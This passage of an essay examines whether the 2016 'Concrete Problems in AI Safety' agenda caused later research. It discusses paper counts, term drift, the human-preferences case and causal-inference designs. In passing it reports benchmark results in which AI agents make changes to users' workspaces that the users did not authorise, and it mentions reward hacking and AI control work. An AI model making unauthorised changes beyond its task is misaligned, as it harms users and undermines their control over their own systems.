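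These works mostly demonstrate the failure or examine how common it is. The 2016 agenda also suggested ten remedies, such as capping the reward or planting "trip wires" that reveal a cheating agent. Assessing those remedies would require a separate search.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues presented scalable oversight mainly as a problem of learning from few rewards. In the simplest experiment they proposed, an agent learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward in only 10% of episodes. They then suggested Atari games, in which the agent would ask for the score at a few well-chosen moments.

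The main lines of later work used a different approach. In 2018 researchers proposed debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and two ways to split a hard evaluation into parts people can handle. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, worked on debate and one of the splitting methods, so an evaluator should apply the outside-team rule here. In 2022 Anthropic researchers replaced some human judgement with written principles. By 2024, other teams were training strong models with weaker supervisors and checking individual reasoning steps instead of only final answers. *Calibrating Conservatism* lists all of this work and a 2025 study of how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised system becomes more capable than its overseer.

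*Calibrating Conservatism* also cites the 2016 agenda for a definition of scalable oversight that the agenda doesn't give. The paper defines it as supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, whereas the agenda was concerned with supervisors who knew what they wanted but couldn't check often. The two problems are related, but either could arise without the other. A search for the original term therefore returns papers on a new problem, whereas term drift usually makes a keyword search miss papers. The 164 conference papers are good evidence that the field is active, but weaker evidence of work on the agenda's original question.

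### Safe exploration and distributional shift

*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) describes a method that closely matches the 2016 agenda's suggestion of human oversight. A person watches an agent learn to play Atari games and substitutes a safe action whenever the agent is about to take a catastrophic one. The agent also receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid catastrophic actions.

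After Safety Gym came out in 2019, much of the work, including Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, turned to keeping a measure of unsafe behavior within a limit. Work on learning under constraints was therefore sustained, but there is much less evidence of sustained work on the agenda's harder problem of building agents that foresee dangers nobody has listed.

Distributional shift had a large literature before 2016. The agenda's goal was systems that perform well on unfamiliar data and detect when they are performing badly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work on both parts, including a 2017 method for detecting unfamiliar inputs and a 2019 benchmark of corrupted images. They also call for harder tests with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy. *Calibrating Conservatism* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds even if the situations an agent meets keep changing, but presents this as one advantage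 of an oversight method. Much of the recent work on distributional shift may likewise appear in papers on other subjects.

### Growth without a place on the list

Interpretability is the largest category in the conference study, with 657 papers (28% of the total), four times as many as scalable oversight. It was not one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues listed. Their paper gave it one line, under "Transparency", in a list of related problems near the end. Because interpretability grew this much without being one of the five, growth in a listed topic is weak evidence that the list caused it.

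The same mistake is possible with newer agendas. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list included a cluster of seven research areas on the inner workings of models, but interpretability had already overtaken adversarial robustness at the conferences in 2023. An evaluator who starts counting in 2025 could credit the list with a trend that began earlier.

Alignment training, the second-largest category with 457 papers, is more closely connected to the agenda. It includes some work that grew out of the 2016 suggestion to train a model that predicts rewards, but also a lot of work on making chatbots useful. Agent foundations is among the smallest categories, with 27 papers.

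Safety research as a whole was also growing quickly. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 104,482 papers from 22 conferences by topic. It found the steepest growth in safety and robustness, and more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment by 2025.

However, their collection is uneven across years. It has only 264 papers from the main machine learning and theory conferences in 2020, compared with 4,703 in 2021, so almost any topic at those conferences will seem to grow sharply between the two years. It also has fewer papers in total for 2025 than for 2023, so a topic that kept the same share of the collection would appear to shrink by about 7% a year over that period.

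### Why a listed problem can look unworked

A low count can have several causes, and each needs a different check.

| Reason | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers dropped it | Search under every name and in neighbouring fields. See whether matches stop for several years and whether the people who began the work have moved on | Side-effect penalties were a candidate, but they reappear in 2025 and 2026 |
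| It has a new name | Apply the codebook's rule to the newest papers without regard to their vocabulary, then see how many a search for the old name would find | Side effects as "harmful success" or "collateral damage" |
| It became ordinary practice | Read the methods sections of papers on other subjects and look for the technique as a routine step | Learning a reward from human judgements |
| The work appears outside conferences | Compare conference papers with preprints, company reports and forum posts | AI control |
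| It is too hard to produce papers | Look for attempts that ended without a result, in grant reports, abandoned drafts and interviews | Value clarification, possibly |

*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures unwanted changes that an agent makes while doing what the user asked. This subject closely matches the agenda's heading, but the paper uses a different name for it, and none of its 40 references is a paper on impact measures.

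Reward learning spread as a technique while its original framing faded. Few people now describe their work as "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", the agenda's main term for its approach to oversight, but chatbot developers routinely train one model to predict human ratings and use it to train another. A search for the agenda's term would miss nearly all of this work.

AI control has only nine papers in the conference study, although Open Philanthropy starred it in 2025 and BlueDot teaches it. Researchers also use control work that hasn't appeared at these conferences. Chen and colleagues, for example, built their benchmark from coding tasks they credit partly to a 2025 preprint on control. Some control papers may also have gone into the monitoring or safeguards categories, so the evaluator should reread the papers in those categories before concluding that the work is mostly unpublished.

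Value clarification means building AI systems that can do moral philosophy, so that people can find and correct mistakes in the goals they give to machines. In the 2022 forum post that followed the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and a co-author described current research on it as "Nothing" and gave it the lowest mark for tractability. That mark was a prediction, because nobody had yet tried and failed, so it does not show that the problem is too hard. A search of later work could find that researchers have since attempted it.

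Such statements also need checking. The same post reported no real attempt to make models averse to gaining power, apart from work the writers had begun. Yet *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* applied attainable utility preservation to that problem in the same year. Agenda authors don't know the whole field better than other researchers do, and they have some reason to present their problems as neglected.

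### Neglected or badly posed?

If a problem passes all these checks and the count is still low, researchers may have neglected something important, or they may have looked at the problem, seen that nobody had stated it in a workable form, and sensibly worked on something else. The side effects problem is the best case for comparing these explanations because there is evidence for both.

Amodei and colleagues themselves made much of the case against impact measures. They pointed out that a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing, depending on how the designer describes the world. They also noted that penalizing an agent's influence could lead it to destroy a vase in order to remove its option of breaking the vase later. These are reasons to doubt that one formula could measure impact in every setting.

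*Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids the difficulty by classifying changes by whether the user authorised them, instead of by their size. But that definition is also open to dispute. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the rate of unauthorised changes falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people who reviewed a sample of the changes could not reach a clear majority on some of them. Someone who thinks the problem is badly posed could reasonably cite this too.

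However, the problem of side effects keeps recurring. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to become more common as agents worked in more complex environments, and thought this might explain why so few people had studied them. On that view, the counts before 2026 were low because the problem was raised early rather than because it was conceptually confused.

In one of its starred areas, Open Philanthropy asked for work on models that skilfully pursue goals their developers forbid, not on models that make mistakes. It expected such mistakes to become less common as models improved. The results from Chen and colleagues only partly support this. The rate of harmful success was clearly lower for Claude Opus 5 (56%) than for Claude Opus 4.8 (72%), but the difference between GPT-5.5-Pro (54%) and GPT-5.6-Sol (51%) was well within the margin of error. All four models did the requested task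 about 90% of the time or more, but they did not take equal care over everything else. The benchmark's selected tasks can't show how fast the problem is fading in ordinary use, but they show that it had not gone away.

Some remedies also work, at least in part. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that making three of the models seek confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. That is a large drop, but the trade-off could not be measured this clearly if the problem were hopelessly confused.

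The critics' objections therefore seem to hold against a universal formula for impact but not against this section's heading, which is another reason to judge each approach separately where the evidence allows. There is no such evidence for value clarification. Hendrycks and a co-author listed objections to it, including that moral philosophy makes no progress and that more intelligent systems will become good at it without special effort. Until somebody attempts one of the smaller steps in the 2021 agenda, such as building a system that does well in a philosophy olympiad, a count of zero is equally consistent with neglect and good judgement.

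## Testing whether an agenda caused the work

A paper can cite an agenda and make real progress on one of its problems even if the agenda had no influence on the work. To test for influence, an evaluator needs evidence that would be different if nobody had written the agenda.

### Other explanations for the same papers

Research on many problems grows without any agenda's help. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 papers at five large AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that only kept its share of papers would have grown eightfold. Reinforcement learning, which several of the 2016 problems concern, grew smoothly throughout the period.

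Other topics grew suddenly. The number of papers with "language model" among their keywords stayed below 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. Jumps like this often follow a change in what researchers can do. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that many key ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when suitable hardware, software and data arrived. Graphics processors, a crucial part of that hardware, came from video games. An agenda published shortly before such a change can look very influential even if hardly anyone read it.

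Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict the jumps. They fixed four criteria using data up to 2021 and tested them on the jumps of 2023 to 2025. Of the topics that met the criteria, 27% took off, twice the base rate of 13.5%. The criteria can't have influenced anyone during those years. So if an agenda's problems take off twice as often as other topics, its authors may have predicted this growth without causing it.

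Sometimes the people who wrote an agenda do the work themselves, with their employers' money and computers. Klinger and colleagues found that AI research involving companies tends to be more influential than academic research, so a laboratory's priorities can spread without a published agenda. The surveys of citing authors suggest that researchers sometimes find the agenda only after choosing their problem.

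A law or a funder can also prompt the work. Toner and Acharya found that the European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, while its output on robustness grew much like the rest of the world's. They suggested that the General Data Protection Regulation, a 2016 EU privacy law, may have accelerated European research on explaining AI decisions. The law has provisions on people's right to an explanation of how their data was processed. Whether that right covers machine learning models is disputed, but the prospect of a legal duty may have been enough to prompt the research.

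This is a plausible guess, and Toner and Acharya presented it only as a guess. Europe may have been strong in interpretability before 2016. A better test would compare the growth of interpretability and robustness within Europe before and after the law, then do the same for the United States. If interpretability began growing faster than robustness only in Europe, the law would be a good explanation. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out the same year, but researchers everywhere could read it, so it would be a poor explanation for a change confined to Europe.

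| If this is the explanation | An evaluator should find |
|---|---|
| The problem was already growing | The rise began before the agenda and didn't steepen afterwards |
| New models or tools made it workable | Unlisted problems that need the same tools grew too |
| The agenda's authors did the work | Most of the growth disappears without papers by them and their close colleagues |
| Researchers added the citation afterwards | Early drafts and proposals don't mention the agenda |
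| A law or funder prompted it | Growth comes mainly from people whom the law or money reached |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same paper, and the agenda may still have contributed something.

### The case of human preferences

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method close to the one that chatbot developers later adopted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to earn as much of the predicted reward as it could. The model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

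P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, P is 73%. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

At first sight, the 2016 agenda seems likely to have led to this work. Two of the paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the agenda, and a third, Shane Legg, had given detailed feedback on it. The experiments also resemble those proposed in the agenda. Under scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict rewards and testing this on simple control tasks, then Atari games, then something like robot locomotion, perhaps with a person supplying the rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a pendulum task, seven Atari games and several simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what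 the agents did.

The paper's two citations of the agenda are less impressive. One comes in a list of works that raise the general concern that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives. The other supports a remark about odd behaviour. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made early in training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and kept the rally going indefinitely. (This bears on a remedy for reward hacking in the agenda, training a fixed reward function in advance, and a coder looking only under scalable oversight would miss it.)

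Neither citation is for the method, which Christiano and colleagues credit to papers from 2012 and 2014. Another team could also easily have chosen the same tasks without having read the agenda. The seven Atari games had appeared together in a 2013 paper, and Christiano and colleagues included the pendulum because it resembled the tasks in earlier work.

The order of events weakens the agenda's claim further.

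| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Several teams publish methods for learning from people's ratings or comparisons |
| 2015 | Christiano starts writing online about training AI on human evaluations, and wins a grant to study human oversight |
| June 2016 | The agenda comes out, with a passage on learning from few rewards that draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays |
| 2017 | Christiano joins OpenAI full time, with Amodei as manager, and the paper appears in June |

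A grant, rather than the agenda, could explain why the work was done. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) records a $50,000 grant for a project on systems that act as a human operator would have, without consulting the operator every time. The web page dates from 2023, but the money came from the institute's 2015 competition.

It is therefore easy to imagine that, without the agenda, Christiano would have written the same essays, received the same grant and joined OpenAI in 2017, and that the paper would have come out with a slightly different introduction. If Christiano's earlier ideas explain both the agenda's passage and the paper, the resemblance between the two is no evidence that one caused the other.

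This rival history is weakest in explaining the collaboration. Christiano has recalled that he planned to begin with simulated feedback until Amodei argued for using real people straight away. If writing the agenda brought the two together, then writing it changed the paper, even if publishing it did not. But the group may have formed for other reasons. While Amodei was still at the Chinese technology company Baidu, Open Philanthropy had already interviewed him, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt together about research goals that industry and other funders might be neglecting.

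Private documents could separate the two histories.

| Document | Evidence for the agenda | Evidence for the rival history |
|---|---|---|
| First project plan | Takes its experiments from the agenda | Takes them from Christiano's essays or the earlier papers |
| First messages between the OpenAI and DeepMind authors | Begin with a draft of the agenda | Begin with something else |
| Managers' reasons for approving the project | Mention the agenda | Rest on Christiano's own arguments |

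On the public evidence, the agenda almost certainly didn't lead Christiano to the problem, though it may have affected who joined the project and when it began. Its effect on other researchers also seems to have been limited at first, since Christiano also recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. If so, a working demonstration probably contributed more to the later growth than the agenda did.

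Christiano has argued that somebody would eventually have trained AI on human feedback, and that doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems. A critic replied that similar work by teams with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence for this. That dispute is about Christiano's influence, which could be large even if the agenda had none.

Two other papers in the 2017 reference list would make better tests of the agenda itself. One is a 2016 workshop paper by David Krueger, Jan Leike and others on agents that incur a penalty for observing their rewards, a setting much like one the agenda describes. The other, by Chelsea Finn and four co-authors, has the agenda's term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" in its title. None of these people wrote the agenda, but Krueger had given feedback on it and Finn had discussed it with its authors. An evaluator could ask both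 teams when they chose their research questions.

### Comparing listed and unlisted problems over time

One case can't show how much agendas matter in general. For that, an evaluator can compare the growth of listed problems with the growth of similar unlisted ones, a method called difference-in-differences. These counts are invented:

| | Five years before the agenda | Five years after | Growth |
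|---|---|---|---|
| Listed problem | 40 papers | 120 papers | 3-fold |
| Comparison problem | 50 papers | 110 papers | 2.2-fold |

The listed problem grew 3/2.2 = 1.36 times as much. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference:

δ = (ln L₁ − ln L₀) − (ln C₁ − ln C₀)

Here L and C are the counts for the listed and comparison problems, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. In this example δ is 0.31, and exp(0.31) is 1.36. If the listed problem would have grown 2.2-fold without the agenda, it would have reached 88 papers, so the agenda added the other 32.

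The calculation assumes that both problems would have grown by the same factor without the agenda. If both would instead have gained the same number of papers, the expected total is 100 and the influence is only 20. Equal factors are usually more realistic in a fast-growing field, but the evaluator should choose between the two assumptions before seeing the counts.

The ratio could also be due to chance. If papers appear independently of one another, its 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 2.2, so these counts are compatible with no influence. Ten times as many papers would narrow the interval to between 1.17 and 1.59. Both intervals are too narrow, because paper counts for different topics diverge for many reasons besides random variation. A more reliable check is to calculate the same ratio for 20 unlisted problems, treating each in turn as if it had been on the list. If four of them have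 ratios above 1.36, the listed problem's ratio is not unusual.

An earlier trend can account for the whole result. Suppose that in the five years before the agenda, the listed problem had already grown 1.5-fold and the comparison 1.1-fold. The ratio of the two is also 1.36, so the listed problem was outgrowing the comparison just as quickly before the agenda appeared. Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one gives 1, meaning no effect. This correction assumes the old trend would have continued, which is uncertain because fast growth often slows down.

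The agenda may also affect the comparison problem. If researchers who came for the listed problem moved on to the comparison problem, it grew more than it otherwise would have. If it would have grown only 1.8-fold without the agenda, the true ratio is 3/1.8 = 1.67, and the estimate of 1.36 is too low. If the agenda instead drew people away from a comparison problem that would have grown 2.6-fold, the true ratio is 3/2.6 = 1.15, and the estimate is too high. Checking what newcomers to the listed problem worked on before helps to show which happened. A more distant comparison problem reduces spillover but is less likely to have grown at the same rate.

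The study of scientific prizes by Jin and colleagues shows how much data a convincing comparison takes. It covers 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and 11,539 topics connected with the winners. Before choosing the five matches for each topic, they collected up to 40 candidates with a similar history, measured by

θ = average of (ln Yᵢ − ln Yⱼ)²

where Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the figures for the prizewinning topic and the candidate. The average covers all six growth measures in each of 11 years, up to and including the prize year.

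Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 39.8% more papers and attracting 36.7% more newcomers than their matches. The matched topics showed no unusual growth after the prize year, so the gap didn't come from a coincidental change in the comparison group. In a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the National Institutes of Health, that funding stayed the same after the prize, so it can't explain the growth in those topics.

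However, only 60% of prizewinning topics grew more than their matched topics, and about half would do so by chance. Many topics may therefore have gained nothing despite the average effect of 40%, and an evaluator who examines only a few listed problems could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. Prize committees, like agenda authors, may choose topics that are about to take off, and ten years of matched growth can't rule this out. The gap also opened in the first year after the prize. Many papers published that soon must have begun before the announcement, so part of the effect may well be the committees' foresight.

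An agenda study faces two further difficulties. First, the prizes were spread over nearly four decades, so other events that coincided with one prize had little effect on the average. The five problems of 2016 all share one date, so anything else that favoured them around then, such as better reinforcement learning, would look like an effect of the agenda. Second, AI topics can grow suddenly. Two topics can both stay small for years, match perfectly and then diverge when a new kind of model suits only one of them. Pooling agendas from different years would help with the first difficulty more than the second. No published study seems to have applied this method to an AI safety agenda.

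The best comparison problems may be ones that an agenda's authors considered and cut. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, with contenders who did not win. Problems that appear only in an agenda's early drafts are like those contenders. If the authors cut some for lack of space, they had found those problems promising too, so comparing them with the listed ones removes much of the effect of the authors' foresight. This advantage disappears if the authors cut the problems because they seemed less promising.

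### Interviews and dated documents

Process tracing means following one case step by step and asking what evidence each explanation would leave behind. If an agenda inspired a project, somebody on the team must have known its contents before the project began. Failing this test rules the claim out, but passing it proves little. In the human-preferences case, the team passes automatically because two of its members wrote the agenda. Other evidence is rare but decisive. For example, an email in which a student switches thesis topics after reading the agenda would be very hard to explain any other way.

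Dated drafts and correspondence are best for establishing the order of events. They can show that a plan existed before the agenda, which rules out the agenda as its source. They are less useful for establishing motives, since people rarely write down why they find a problem interesting, and applicants may name an agenda in a proposal only to please a funder.

Interviews can recover motives and conversations that left no written record, but people tend to remember their choices as tidier than they were. The people who wrote the agenda also have a stake in the answer. Interviewing people who considered a listed problem and chose something else is also useful, because they can say what the agenda failed to change.

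The nearest example is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how things might go wrong, what the field should do and how it has done so far. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, so an evaluator who interviewed only one circle of researchers could get a misleading answer. The interviews weren't about the influence of a particular agenda, and 17 is too few to measure how common influence is. Even if none of 17 randomly chosen researchers credited an agenda, the true share who would do so could be as high as 16%.

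Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants traced a few links from the Future of Life Institute's letter and call for proposals to government funding. Nobody seems to have published a similar study that follows the problems listed in an AI safety agenda through drafts and correspondence.

### Accidents of exposure, and deliberate ones

Sometimes chance decides who comes across an agenda. A conference may move a talk about it to a time when half the intended audience can't attend, or a course may assign it to one of two otherwise similar classes. If the people who saw it and the people who missed it were alike beforehand, a later difference in what they work on is good evidence of influence. Such accidents are rare, and the evaluator has to check that chance really did decide who saw the agenda, because people who went to a workshop on AI safety, for example, were probably interested already.

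A funder could create the accident on purpose. Suppose it sends a new agenda to 500 of 1,000 doctoral students, chosen at random. Of those who receive it, 60% read it, compared with 20% of the others, who find it themselves. Three years later, 7% of the first group and 5% of the second are working on a listed problem. The estimated effect of reading the agenda is

(7 − 5) / (60 − 20) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

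This applies to students who read the agenda only because the funder sent it. It assumes that receiving the agenda affected their choices only by getting them to read it, and that students who received it didn't pass it on to the other group. Even with 1,000 students, the two-point difference between the groups has a 95% interval from about −1 to 5, so the experiment would need to be several times larger to reliably detect a difference of that size.

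Agenda authors could also take 20 problems that they consider equally good, publish ten at random and hold the rest back for two years. This would rule out foresight as an explanation, because the same people would have chosen both sets. But the experiment would have little statistical power. If the growth of different problems typically varies by a factor of about two, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if listing a problem multiplied its papers by about 2.5, compared with the gap of 1.4 in the prize study.

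Delaying publication of an urgent safety problem could also do harm. A milder version would name all 20 problems but give only ten, chosen at random, a full page with suggested experiments. This would test whether detailed treatment matters, a result authors could act on. No published study seems to have used any of these designs on an AI safety agenda.

### Legitimacy and shared vocabulary

Defenders of agendas can reply that all these tests measure the wrong effect. On their view, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly made safety a respectable subject for machine learning researchers, whichever problem they chose.

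There is some evidence that AI safety research needed to become respectable. Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed how often researchers insisted that talks should stick to short-term issues. The agenda offered them a way into the subject. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. A year later, according to jefftk (2017) in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei similarly thought that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other machine learning research. A student could show an adviser the agenda, which had authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, without seeming eccentric.

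If this is right, comparing listed and unlisted problems would miss the effect. Suppose the agenda doubled the amount of work on every safety problem. Work on listed and unlisted problems would have grown by the same factor, so an evaluator would wrongly report no influence. The agenda could even have contributed to the growth of interpretability, which it barely mentioned.

But this argument can explain any result, since growth in work on either listed or unlisted problems would support it. Other things were also making the subject respectable, including the 2015 open letter, which had 8,600 signatures by the time the agenda cited it. The White House symposia suggest that AI's risks were already a mainstream topic, even if many speakers wanted to discuss only near-term risks.

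The claim can still be tested if its defenders commit to predictions. Legitimacy should matter most to people who are still building a reputation, so the ratio of students and junior academics to established professors should be higher among people who moved into safety than among those who moved into other new topics. Advisers and hiring committees should remember objections to safety research that faded after 2016, and some should mention the agenda unprompted when interviewed. If researchers moved in mainly after chatbots became popular, the agenda would be a poor explanation.

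An experiment could test directly whether listing a problem in an agenda gives it legitimacy. An evaluator could show academics a thesis proposal on an unfamiliar safety problem and ask whether they would supervise it. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see that researchers at leading laboratories had listed the problem in an agenda. If that half agreed to supervise more often, the result would show that such lists can confer legitimacy today, though not how much the 2016 list did.

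Shared vocabulary is easier to trace. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), itself an agenda, builds on "taxonomies and problem definitions" from earlier writers, citing "Concrete Problems" and seven other works in the same sentence. This is good evidence that the field was developing a common language, but weak evidence for the influence of any one contributor.

Some terms can be better evidence of an agenda's influence than others. "Safe exploration" was in use before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, so the term's spread can't be credited to that agenda. The agenda calls another problem "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in its main text. An evaluator could search for both phrases in work from before June 2016 and, if they were rare, trace who used them next and whether those people cited the agenda or knew its authors.

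The spread of an agenda's terms matters little unless it changes the research. Amodei hoped to connect work that was scattered across separate literatures. If the shared names helped, papers from those literatures should have cited one another more often after adopting them, and the increase should be larger than among papers on problems whose names never caught on. The evaluator would also have to check what the terms mean in each paper. Researchers now use "scalable oversight" for a different problem from the one in the agenda, so two papers can share the phrase but have little relevance to each other.
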